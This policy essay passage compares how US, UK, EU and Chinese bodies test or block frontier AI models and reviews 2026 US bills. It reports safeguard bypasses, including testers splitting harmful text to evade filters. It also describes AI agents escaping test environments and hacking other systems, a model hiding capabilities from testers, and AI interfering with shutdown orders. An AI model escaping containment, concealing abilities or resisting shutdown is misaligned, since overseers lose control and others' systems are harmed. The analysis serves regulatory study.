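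| U.S. Commerce Department | Yes, through export controls | Only through its testing centre, CAISI | Yes |
| CAISI | None | Set by the administration, not by statute | Yes, in its latest budget request |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | Set by ministers, not by statute | None of its own |
| EU AI Office | Yes, for general-purpose models | Yes, in law | Yes |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Yes, for services offered to the public | Partly, through testing standards | Yes, alongside security |

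The American case is the oddest, because the government has blocked a model while denying that it licenses them.

### The June 2026 order

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on 2 June 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can give the government access for up to 30 days before a planned release to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

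The order states that these provisions do not authorize mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits, so on paper it created no new blocking power.

The order did create some duties to promote safe practice. The Treasury had to form a clearinghouse with willing companies to find software vulnerabilities and distribute patches, and another agency had to help organisations such as rural hospitals and community banks get defensive tools. But it provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal year 2027. The paper also warns that the voluntary reviews could miss dangers if major developers stayed out, if the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or if the review period was too short.

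### The export controls on Claude Fable

A week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of one model. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a few partners, for defensive cybersecurity.

On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from both models, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut the models down for everybody. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, a note by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes this as the first known use of American export controls of this kind. The department used a blocking power, regardless of what the order said about licensing.

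The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. With the right prompts, the model had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the directive gave no details and that officials had provided only verbal evidence.

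Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the same demonstration. If that is right, the ban was probably a false refusal. The harm H in the threshold model should include only the harm that a model adds to what attackers can already do, and the banned model would have added very little.

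Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching that conclusion, and the government has not published its own evidence. There is also a reasonable case for a short suspension. Three days after the release, officials could not have known whether the technique would stop at minor vulnerabilities or open up everything Mythos could do. They needed a quick test of how far the bypass went, but there was no agreed way to measure this. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have since begun drafting one. It would score a bypass on how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find.

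To get the controls lifted, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The department's own testers may therefore have thought the old safeguards were strong even though their superiors were worried about them, but it is not clear when the testers reached that view.

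The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future models. He reserved the right to reimpose the controls, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Bove (2026) calls the result a "fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

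Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and safeguards, technical staff to work alongside them, and a large amount of computing power. These promises fit Henry and Ottaviani's finding that a veto makes firms supply more evidence. The ban doesn't fully explain them, because Anthropic had already been working with government testers for nearly two years. However, testers who rely on a developer's staff and computers are less independent of it.

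### The delayed release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6 while Anthropic's models were offline. Lutnick discussed the release with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and wanted to be sure all relevant parts of the government had tested and approved the model, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). A source told Axios that the government stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

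On 26 June OpenAI released the model only to customers the government had cleared. OpenAI supplied the names and officials responded, as Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*. OpenAI called its cooperation voluntary, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users.

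CAISI tested the model further, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then announced a public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the limited release. Roytburg and Nolan report that OpenAI was planning two more weeks of human testing before the launch. If it would have done this testing without the government's request, the request added almost no delay.

### Blocking without a published standard

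The White House denies that it approved GPT-5.6. "No such permission is required or granted," an official said in a statement to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". This seems correct as a description of the law, since OpenAI received a request rather than an order.

But OpenAI received that request while the government was keeping a competitor's best models off the market, and few companies would have tested whether they could refuse in that situation. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told reporters that the United States had an "informal" licensing regime without consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor licensing regime".

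The framework that the June order called for could have addressed some of this criticism. An official confirmed that the administration had finished it on time but gave no details of its contents (CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*). Even the leading developers had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August (Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Neither the companies nor the government has to publish the results of a review, or even say that one took place (CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Altman said in September that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and found the process "productive".

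The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covers, who has access to it, and whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the administration to publish the framework. The administration left most open-source developers out of the preview, so they may have to decide whether to take part without knowing what the review involves.

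There is a fair case for the export controls. The administration feared that military or intelligence agencies in China and Russia would misuse the models, Congress had not given it a process designed for AI, and export controls were quick and already legal. Keeping the benchmark classified also makes sense. If it were public, developers could train a model to do badly on its tasks, and attackers could learn what the government can detect.

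This justifies hiding the test questions, but it is a much weaker reason to hide which models the framework covers, how long reviews take or what happens to a model that does badly. Hiding these details also means smaller developers get none of the benefit Henry and Ottaviani found in an early commitment to a standard.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, argues that the result of this approach could be worse than an "FDA for AI". The Cato Institute, which published the article, generally opposes FDA-style regulation, but Londoño points out that a regime set up by Congress would at least have to give public reasons for its decisions and allow appeals. Anthropic similarly says that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a transparent process set out in law.

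Anthropic had worked with the American government and the UK AI Security Institute to test Fable's safeguards before releasing it, so Londoño goes too far in saying that the Fable episode shows what happens to companies that refuse to be tested. Cooperating did not protect Anthropic, which is the more worrying lesson for developers.

In September the administration turned towards what Trump called "self-policing". Six companies signed a one-page accord promising internal controls, audits and outside evaluations, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. If each company chooses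 and pays its own auditor, this repeats the arrangement that produced nearly useless pollution reports in Gujarat.

### The American testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) began under President Biden as the U.S. AI Safety Institute. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the think tank IFP, its jobs under the administration's AI Action Plan include developing evaluations and standards, monitoring AI progress and bringing experts into government.

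The centre can't block anything, but its tests have led developers to fix problems. In 2025 it found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over the computer the agent was using. OpenAI fixed them within one business day and has since asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support, which suggests that the company finds the testing useful.

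CAISI's funding is small for the work it does. Congress gave NIST $55 million for AI research and measurement in the 2026 fiscal year, including $10 million for CAISI, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026). IFP puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers even that far too low. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* calls it a "tiny" division with about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget.

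NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026) proposes raising CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million. The stated aims are to speed up AI innovation, spread American AI abroad and help the United States dominate the market. These are duties to promote the industry. The extra money could still pay for good tests, but a tester with these goals has a reason to judge American models less strictly than foreign ones.

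The centre has also had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026, the administration hired and fired one director within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST became acting director (Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). By August the centre had stopped publishing its evaluations, and members of Congress were asking why.

In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. An administration official said the reason was coordination problems with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The move could give the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Critics told the Associated Press that it could also lead the White House to change or suppress findings that AI companies disliked. A statute might protect the centre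 better, and in June a House committee approved a bill that would write the centre into law (Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026)).

The centre's limited role in the June order is another sign of weakness. The order had the National Security Agency decide which models are covered and gave NIST only a consulting role. That may be sensible for cyberattacks, where the agency has far more expertise, but the order's benchmark doesn't cover biological weapons or models that escape their developers' control.

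### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute is the clearest example of a body that promotes safe practice but cannot block anything. The government opened it in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. It belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the technology industry. Its budget is about £66 million a year.

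Through its Alignment Project, the institute also funds outside research on keeping AI systems under human control. The fund began in 2025 with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by early 2026, when it awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI and Anthropic are among the contributors. Their funding is less worrying than a developer paying for tests of its own models, though it would be a problem if contributors could steer grants away from questions that are awkward for them.

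The institute also writes Inspect, free software for running tests. METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, replaced its own system with Inspect, which is a good sign of its quality.

In December 2025 the institute reported that it had tested more than 30 models and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tried. But safeguards were becoming harder to bypass. Its experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general method of bypassing one model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later.

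The institute probably helped developers make some of that improvement. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how government testers got past the company's filters by splitting harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. Anthropic used the findings to improve the filters. The company chose to publish this account, so it may leave out advice that the company rejected.

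The institute's main weakness is that it relies on developers for access to their models. In November 2023 leading developers agreed in principle to let governments test models before release. In April 2024 Politico reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not yet done so. Later that year the institute tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before their release, and early access has since become more common. But developers can still decide what to share and when, and the institute can't make them wait for test results before releasing a model.

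The institute also depends on decisions by the US government. If the unpublished American framework limited what developers could share with foreign governments, the institute could lose access to the most important models through no fault of its own.

A law could reduce this dependence. Before it won the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the developers of the most powerful models, and ministers later said they would put the institute on a statutory footing. The government then repeatedly delayed the bill. Legal powers would help with British releases, but American developers that now show testers unfinished models to get free advice might reveal less if the same testers could block a release.

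### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, created the AI Office in 2024. The office has a legal mandate both to promote safe practice and to block models. The EU's AI Act requires the Commission to use the office to build expertise in AI, and requires the office to help industry and outside experts write codes of practice. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has also been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict or withdraw them from the market, and fine their developers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

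This isn't approval regulation, because a developer doesn't need permission before releasing a model. The office can only order changes or a withdrawal afterwards.

The supporting duties have produced more so far. In July 2025 the Commission published a code of practice that independent experts had drafted using comments from hundreds of organisations. The code explains how developers can meet the Act's requirements, including how to assess severe risks before release. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, but Meta refused. The office also invited bids that year for contracts worth about €9 million to develop tests for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

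Developers had to follow the EU AI Act's rules for new general-purpose models from August 2025, a year before the Commission could fine them. This gave the AI Office time to explain the rules before enforcing them. But every company knew when the fines would begin, so signatures on the code of practice are weak evidence of what advice can achieve without the threat of fines.

The Commission seems to have used its new powers mainly to ask questions. By mid-October it had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models, according to Euronews. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both, possibly before the end of the month.

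These would be difficult first cases because the Act generally exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this exemption covers the incidents. If they are right, the EU's regulator has strong powers over released models but little authority over one of the most dangerous stages of development.

The AI Office also has to promote the industry. Its tasks include encouraging European companies to develop and adopt AI, and it belongs to the Commission department responsible for Europe's digital economy. Japan's nuclear safety agency was in a similar position before Fukushima. The conflict between promoting and regulating AI may be weaker in Europe for now, because most frontier developers are American. A regulator that wanted to help European companies could have a reason to be too strict with American ones. The Office's response to a serious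 problem at Mistral, France's leading AI developer, would therefore be a better test of its independence than its treatment of American companies.

### China's registration system

China comes closest to requiring approval before release. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion or mobilise people. In practice this covers most chatbots. The Cyberspace Administration of China, which also polices online content, runs the system with its provincial offices.

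The state's technical committee for cybersecurity standards published requirements in 2024. A company must prepare at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the first group and no more than 5 percent of the second, so a company can't pass by making its model refuse everything. The committee also requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. A national standard based on these requirements took effect in November 2025.

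China has been more open than the United States about its pass marks, which developers can read in advance. How officials apply them is less clear. An employee of a Chinese AI company told the Financial Times in 2024 that the company had failed the first time for unclear reasons and that the whole process took months.

China's tests mostly concern what a chatbot says. Many of the 31 risks involve political content, discrimination, privacy and commercial misconduct. A model could pass and still be very good at finding ways to hack computers. Separate government guidance from 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is not binding. The rules also exempt companies that develop or use a model without offering it to the public in China, such as those that use it only internally or sell it only abroad.

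The authorities had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them in that year, so the system has not kept companies from releasing large numbers of products. But the government doesn't publish how many applications it turns down or how many companies give up, so outsiders can't calculate a refusal rate. They also can't easily tell whether the tests prevented serious harm, as opposed to speech that the government disliked.

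### Comparing the four

CAISI and the British institute are the easiest bodies to compare. They began in the same year, test many of the same models, and can't block any of them. Yet the British institute publishes major reports and funds research around the world, while the American centre has stopped publishing its evaluations. Their mandates explain little of this difference, because neither had a statutory duty to promote safe practice. The British institute has had about eight times as much money and more political support. Giving CAISI such a duty but leaving its funding at $10 million would probably change very little.

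The Fable ban is also only one case, but it shows that a government can get a developer to change its safeguards within three weeks. No study of advice covered here found a change made that quickly. The ban doesn't show that the change was worth making, and the British institute has obtained many changes without taking a product away from its users.

The four governments deal with many of the same developers, and a safeguard that Anthropic improves after a British test also protects users in Europe and America. If serious AI accidents became less common in one country, researchers would therefore find it very hard to tell which government had caused the decline. The four governments' records are also too short for comparing accident rates.

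The EU may provide better evidence over the next few years, because its AI Office had duties to promote safe practice for two years before it gained the power to impose penalties. If Holmstrom and Milgrom are right, investigations with deadlines and public attention will draw the office's experts away from developing tests. The Commission could make this easy to check by publishing each year how many of the office's staff work on investigations and how many on developing tests.

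## What AI laws and proposals ask of their regulators

American AI bills and laws include several ways to stop a dangerous model, but few ways to find out which models are dangerous. The table compares four federal bills with three state laws on frontier models.

| Law or bill | Power to block or recall | Must run or fund tests | Must fund safety research | Must publish standards | Main deadlines | Must weigh benefits | Status in December 2026 |
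|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Yes, before deployment | Must monitor for dangerous capabilities | None listed | Must set safety rules | Development pauses until the rules exist | None listed | In committee in both chambers |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, after an incident | No | No | Voluntary ones, for shutdowns | 90 days for rules, 180 for standards | No | In a House committee |
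| FRONTIER Act | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent | No, private verifiers assess developers | No | Minimum rules for developers' safety plans | 180 days for the main rules | Yes, when verifiers judge safeguards | In House committees, and under revision |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | Yes, if a developer refuses testing | Yes | Must develop containment methods | Yes | 90 days to start, 360 for a permanent plan | None listed | Not passed |
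| California's SB 53 | No | No | Only a plan for public computing | No | Developers report incidents within 15 days | No | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | No | No | Developers report incidents within 72 hours | No | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | No | No, but developers need independent audits | No | No | Annual audits from 2028 | No | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |

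The federal bills will lapse if Congress doesn't pass them by 3 January 2027, and their sponsors would then have to reintroduce them. Democrats will control both chambers from that date, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Both totals are well short of the two-thirds they would need to override a veto by President Trump.

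### Approval by a new department

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would permanently ban AI that exceeds human cognitive ability or could destroy or disempower humanity. A new Department of Artificial Intelligence would enforce the ban, and other advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

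Nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy an unreleased one, until the department was fully staffed and had made its rules (The Standard, 2026). The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act.

Developers usually gain from a weak regulator, but the pause in this bill would give them a strong reason to lobby for a well-funded one. But a president could leave the regulator's posts empty to prolong the pause, or fill them with anybody available to end it.

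*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, lists the department's main tasks. The department would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage and supervise the removal of any it found. A board of experts would advise it. The department could hardly monitor systems this way without good tests, but the summary mentions neither a duty to develop them nor a research fund.

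### Shutdown after an incident

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would have the Department of Homeland Security require large operators to keep the ability to shut down their systems. The department could also order a slowdown or shutdown after a "covered incident", such as an AI system interfering with an order to shut it down, hiding a capability from a monitor, or doing something unintended that kills at least 10 people. Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the bill in July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that one of its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

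Lieu has described this as a power over any model that "poses a catastrophic risk". The bill's text is narrower. The department must first determine that an incident has occurred, so alarming test results would not be enough. The bill also excludes anything that happens during structured testing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) therefore asks whether the bill would have covered the Hugging Face break-in, which began in an internal test of a model OpenAI had not released.

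The department's only clear duty to promote safe practice would be to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down. This task is small but useful, because suddenly switching off a system that hospitals or power companies rely on could itself hurt people. The bill would require the department to consider that danger, and whether to require backups, when it writes its rules.

### Private verifiers and emergency orders

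The *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026, is much more detailed. Large developers would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and hire an auditor every year to check that they were following it. Developers would have to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The very largest would also have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether their safeguards were good enough.

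Under the bill, an AI model is good enough if its expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. This is almost the same as society's approval rule in the simplest model of a regulator. But the bill doesn't specify whose benefits count, and a verifier that counted the developer's profits would accept a somewhat riskier AI model.

The Commerce Secretary could issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use if it presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The order could therefore apply to models that a developer uses internally but has not released, which a veto over release would not cover.

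Under the bill, federal officials, including the president, would have no other way to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. If this had been the law in June, the Secretary could still have suspended Claude Fable 5 for 18 days. But the order would have had to describe the danger and what Anthropic could do to get the suspension lifted, and the company could have asked for a hearing. A technique for finding minor software vulnerabilities would probably not have met the bill's definition of a catastrophic risk. The government might still have used export controls by giving a different reason, such as military competition with China.

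One part of the bill could discourage the department from developing tests. Before issuing a final order, the Secretary must prepare a technical assessment using any relevant methods the department has published, but nothing requires the department to publish any. A Secretary who wanted to act quickly would have a reason not to publish them, since each method would add work before the next order. Congress could fix this by requiring the department to publish methods by a certain date, while still letting it act without them in an emergency.

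The bill also gives very few resources to the people who would carry it out. A new under secretary of commerce would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety plans, the licensing of verifiers and several other subjects. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an earlier draft gave much of this work to CAISI, the government's existing testing centre. That draft authorised $100 million a year for three years and let the centre pay technical experts more than ordinary civil servants. The bill as introduced authorises no money and allows fees only to cover the cost of registering developers.

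These details may change. Trahan is reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would add audits and disclosures about AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

### A duty to test

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, has the clearest duty to develop tests. It would create a programme in the Energy Department to run standardised and classified tests of advanced AI systems. According to a summary on Congress Docket, the programme would tell developers what risks it found and use the evidence to write standards and containment protocols. The U.S. Senate text would also require the department to use what it learned to recommend permanent rules to Congress within 360 days.

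Developers that deployed a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. But they would only have to take the tests and would not have to pass them. The bill would therefore let the government collect evidence about a model, but the government could not block the model based on that evidence until Congress acted again.

Other proposals would have NIST, CAISI's parent agency, develop tests and standards. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, it would write standards for using AI agents securely, and under Senator Mark Warner's SAFE AI Act, it would lead the testing and verification of models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress passed one of these together with the AI Kill Switch Act, NIST would develop the tests and Homeland Security would hold the blocking power. Homeland Security could then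 ignore NIST's results unless the law required it to respond to them.

### What the states require

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office. It also protects employees who report dangers. The office receives information but doesn't test or approve models.

SB 53 contains one provision that could support safety research. It sets up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers access to the expensive hardware that AI work requires. The plan is due by January 2027, but this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it. CalCompute is also meant to help more people develop AI, so the provision is partly a duty to promote the industry. If California builds the cluster, safety researchers could have to compete with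 start-ups for time on it unless the state reserves some for safety research.

New York's legislature came closer to restricting releases in 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments agreed with Governor Kathy Hochul removed the ban and made the law much more like California's. An office in the state's financial regulator will oversee the law, and developers have already begun to register.

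Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits could show whether developers keep their promises. But if developers choose their own auditors, the audits could have the same weakness as the old pollution audits in Gujarat.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would prevent states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in transparency, outside audits or incident reporting. That could make much of all three state laws unenforceable. CalCompute would probably be unaffected because it doesn't require anything of developers. According to Broadband Breakfast, Trahan outlined a version in November that would preserve state laws that are stricter than the federal one. Lieu also opposes making federal standards a ceiling.

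### A model whose risk no test can settle

Suppose a developer has finished a model that might help someone make a biological weapon. Existing tests suggest it would give little help, but the testers suspect it is hiding what it can do. A test that could settle the question would take two years to build.

The AI Kill Switch Act would not require anyone to build the test, and the developer could release the model immediately. Homeland Security could act if the model later hid a capability from a monitor in ordinary use. But someone would first have to notice the concealment, and the test was meant to make that possible.

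The FRONTIER Act leaves the job to private verifiers. Each would propose its own methods when applying for a licence and explain how it would keep them up to date. The under secretary would have to revoke the licence of a verifier whose methods had become obsolete. Verifiers would therefore have some reason to develop a better test, which they would fund from developers' fees. But developers could choose among licensed verifiers, so a verifier that spent two years building an expensive test, which its customers' models might then fail, could easily lose business to a cheaper competitor.

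The licensing rules could also prevent any verification if applied strictly. The under secretary can license a verifier only after finding that its plan is adequate to ensure that the models it assesses meet the bill's standard. If no adequate test exists for biological weapons, no verifier qualifies. Developers don't have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary licenses the first one, so without a license that duty would never begin. In practice, the under secretary would probably license verifiers with weak tests and hope that they improved.

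Meanwhile, the developer could release the model unless the Commerce Secretary stopped it. A verifier that thought the risk was imminent would have to tell the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then issue a provisional order for up to 45 days, then a renewable final order for up to 90 days. Keeping the model off the market for the whole two years would take both orders and seven renewals, each requiring a new finding that the risk was still imminent. The developer could also challenge the final order in court, where a suspicion that the model was hiding something might not be enough to justify the order.

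Under the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, the developer would have to wait for the department's approval, which would presumably require evidence that the model was safe. The developer would lose revenue every month it couldn't provide that evidence, so it might pay for the test itself or share the cost with competitors whose models had the same problem. The department might also build the test at taxpayers' expense to carry out its monitoring duties, but Sanders and Casar's summary doesn't commit it to doing so.

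Whether waiting is right depends on how large the possible harm is. In the earlier example of a product with a 0.9 chance of being safe, even a two-year delay would be worthwhile if the possible harm were 1,000, but if it were 50, the delay would hold back a product worth having.

The bill's initial pause could also slow work on the test, because it would forbid anyone to fine-tune a covered system. Researchers often fine-tune a model to bring out abilities it may be hiding. Without an exception for safety research, the pause could delay work the department needs to approve models safely.

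The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act has the opposite gap. The Energy Department would have to work on the problem and pay for it, but a developer that cooperated could release the model in the meantime. A legislature could combine the department's duty to develop tests with a power to block the release of the few models that those tests can't yet clear. It would also need to give the department enough money to do the work, or the hold could last for years.

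### A standards body that the industry pays for

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed another way to build the tests, based on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. As *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, 2026) describes the plan, developers would submit models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive abilities. Taking part would be voluntary at first, but would become a condition of releasing a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

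The plan's order is sensible because the body would gain experience with tests before anyone's permission depended on them. Industry money could pay for far more testing than the $10 million Congress gave CAISI. Thirty days would not be long enough to build the missing test in the biological weapons example, but a body with a permanent staff could start before a model arrived. The plan leaves open what would count as proof that the process worked, and companies that disliked the results would have a reason to keep arguing that it was not ready to become compulsory.

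Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy think a body like FINRA could work, but they worry about who pays. They compare it with the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which earned their fees from the companies whose debt they rated. Their answer is to give three kinds of work separate organisations and separate money:

| Work | Who would do or pay for it |
|---|---|
| Defining what "safe" and "tested" mean | Neutral funders, with no money from AI companies |
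| Building shared testing tools | AI companies, perhaps through an engineering group such as MLCommons |
| Evaluating models | Institutions with a record of public service, such as RAND and the Center for Democracy & Technology |

Companies would promise money and access to their models together, for several years at a time, so that they couldn't quietly withdraw either. The access would include models they use only internally. The government would use classified information about threats to help design tests, but it would not write them.

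This separation would help keep an agency from trusting its own test too much, because the people evaluating a model would not have written the standard it had to meet. It would also make coordination harder, because evaluators are often the first to notice that a standard is vague or that a testing tool gives misleading results, and they would need a quick way to get another organisation to fix it.

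Finding neutral funding may be the hardest part. Congress has been reluctant to provide it, and charities may not want to fund a permanent public function. A compulsory levy on developers would be a reasonable compromise if they had no say over how the standards body spent it, although Nguyen and colleagues would rule out any industry funding for standards.

Three days after Hassabis published the plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a FINRA-based proposal that it had developed with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's involvement. The accord that six companies signed with the White House in September relies on internal controls and outside auditors instead.

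### Licences, continuous oversight or no vetting

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a campaign group that wants governments to prevent superintelligence, argues for licensing first. It proposes an independent commission with members from both parties. Developers would need a licence to train a model with more than 10²⁵ operations and another to build an application on a licensed model. Data centres that could perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would also need a licence. A centre of that size would take over three years to perform 10²⁵ operations by itself, so the commission would license many facilities far too small to train a frontier model.

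Applicants would have to show that their systems were controllable, so developers would do much of the work of finding suitable tests. The commission would also have to promote safe practice by writing safety standards and building up a staff able to assess threats. ControlAI suggests that the commission, like the FDA, fund its work by charging fees to the companies it regulates. Congress at first let the FDA spend its fees only on work before approval, which suggests that the law should reserve part of the commission's fees for research.

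ControlAI would also forbid using AI systems to improve other AI systems. The leading developers already do a growing share of their research this way, so they would have to change how they work. The commission would need a way to detect violations inside a company.

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, thinks tests before release get too much attention. He argues in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime* (2026) that nobody can predict every task, tool and setting that an AI system will encounter. He would keep these tests as a baseline but have regulators concentrate on how systems behave in use. Companies that monitored their systems in good faith, disclosed incidents and fixed problems quickly would get some legal protection. Nguyen and colleagues similarly recommend certifying a developer's processes and its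 continuous monitoring rather than one model's results on a single day.

A regulator of this kind would still need to promote safe practice by investigating incidents, working out which signs of trouble to measure and sharing what it learned with other developers. Stoica co-founded Arena, a company that evaluates AI models, and so has a commercial interest in the idea, but the point about unpredictable uses is a good one.

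Stoica's comparison with people is less convincing for the worst risks. A society can usually wait to act until a person commits a crime, because one person can do limited damage and the police can make an arrest. If a developer publishes the weights of a model that can help make a biological weapon, nobody can take them back. Continuous oversight suits harms that are common enough to learn from, but the regulator may have no earlier incidents to study before a catastrophe.

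Other critics accept regulation in advance but would aim it at companies rather than models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would apply a law to developers that spend more than a certain amount on AI research or computing power, regardless of the size of any particular model. Their main example is o1-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed a bill to regulate AI models. The model beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's training threshold. It did well partly because it spent more time working through each question, which a training threshold doesn't measure.

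Regulating the company would also cover risks that don't come from any one model, such as an employee sabotaging the company's safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the main task of regulation, at least for now, may be to help the public and policymakers understand the risks. Their proposal is compatible with many rules, including strict ones. But if reducing uncertainty comes first, a regulator's duty to gather evidence and develop ways of measuring danger matters more than its blocking powers.

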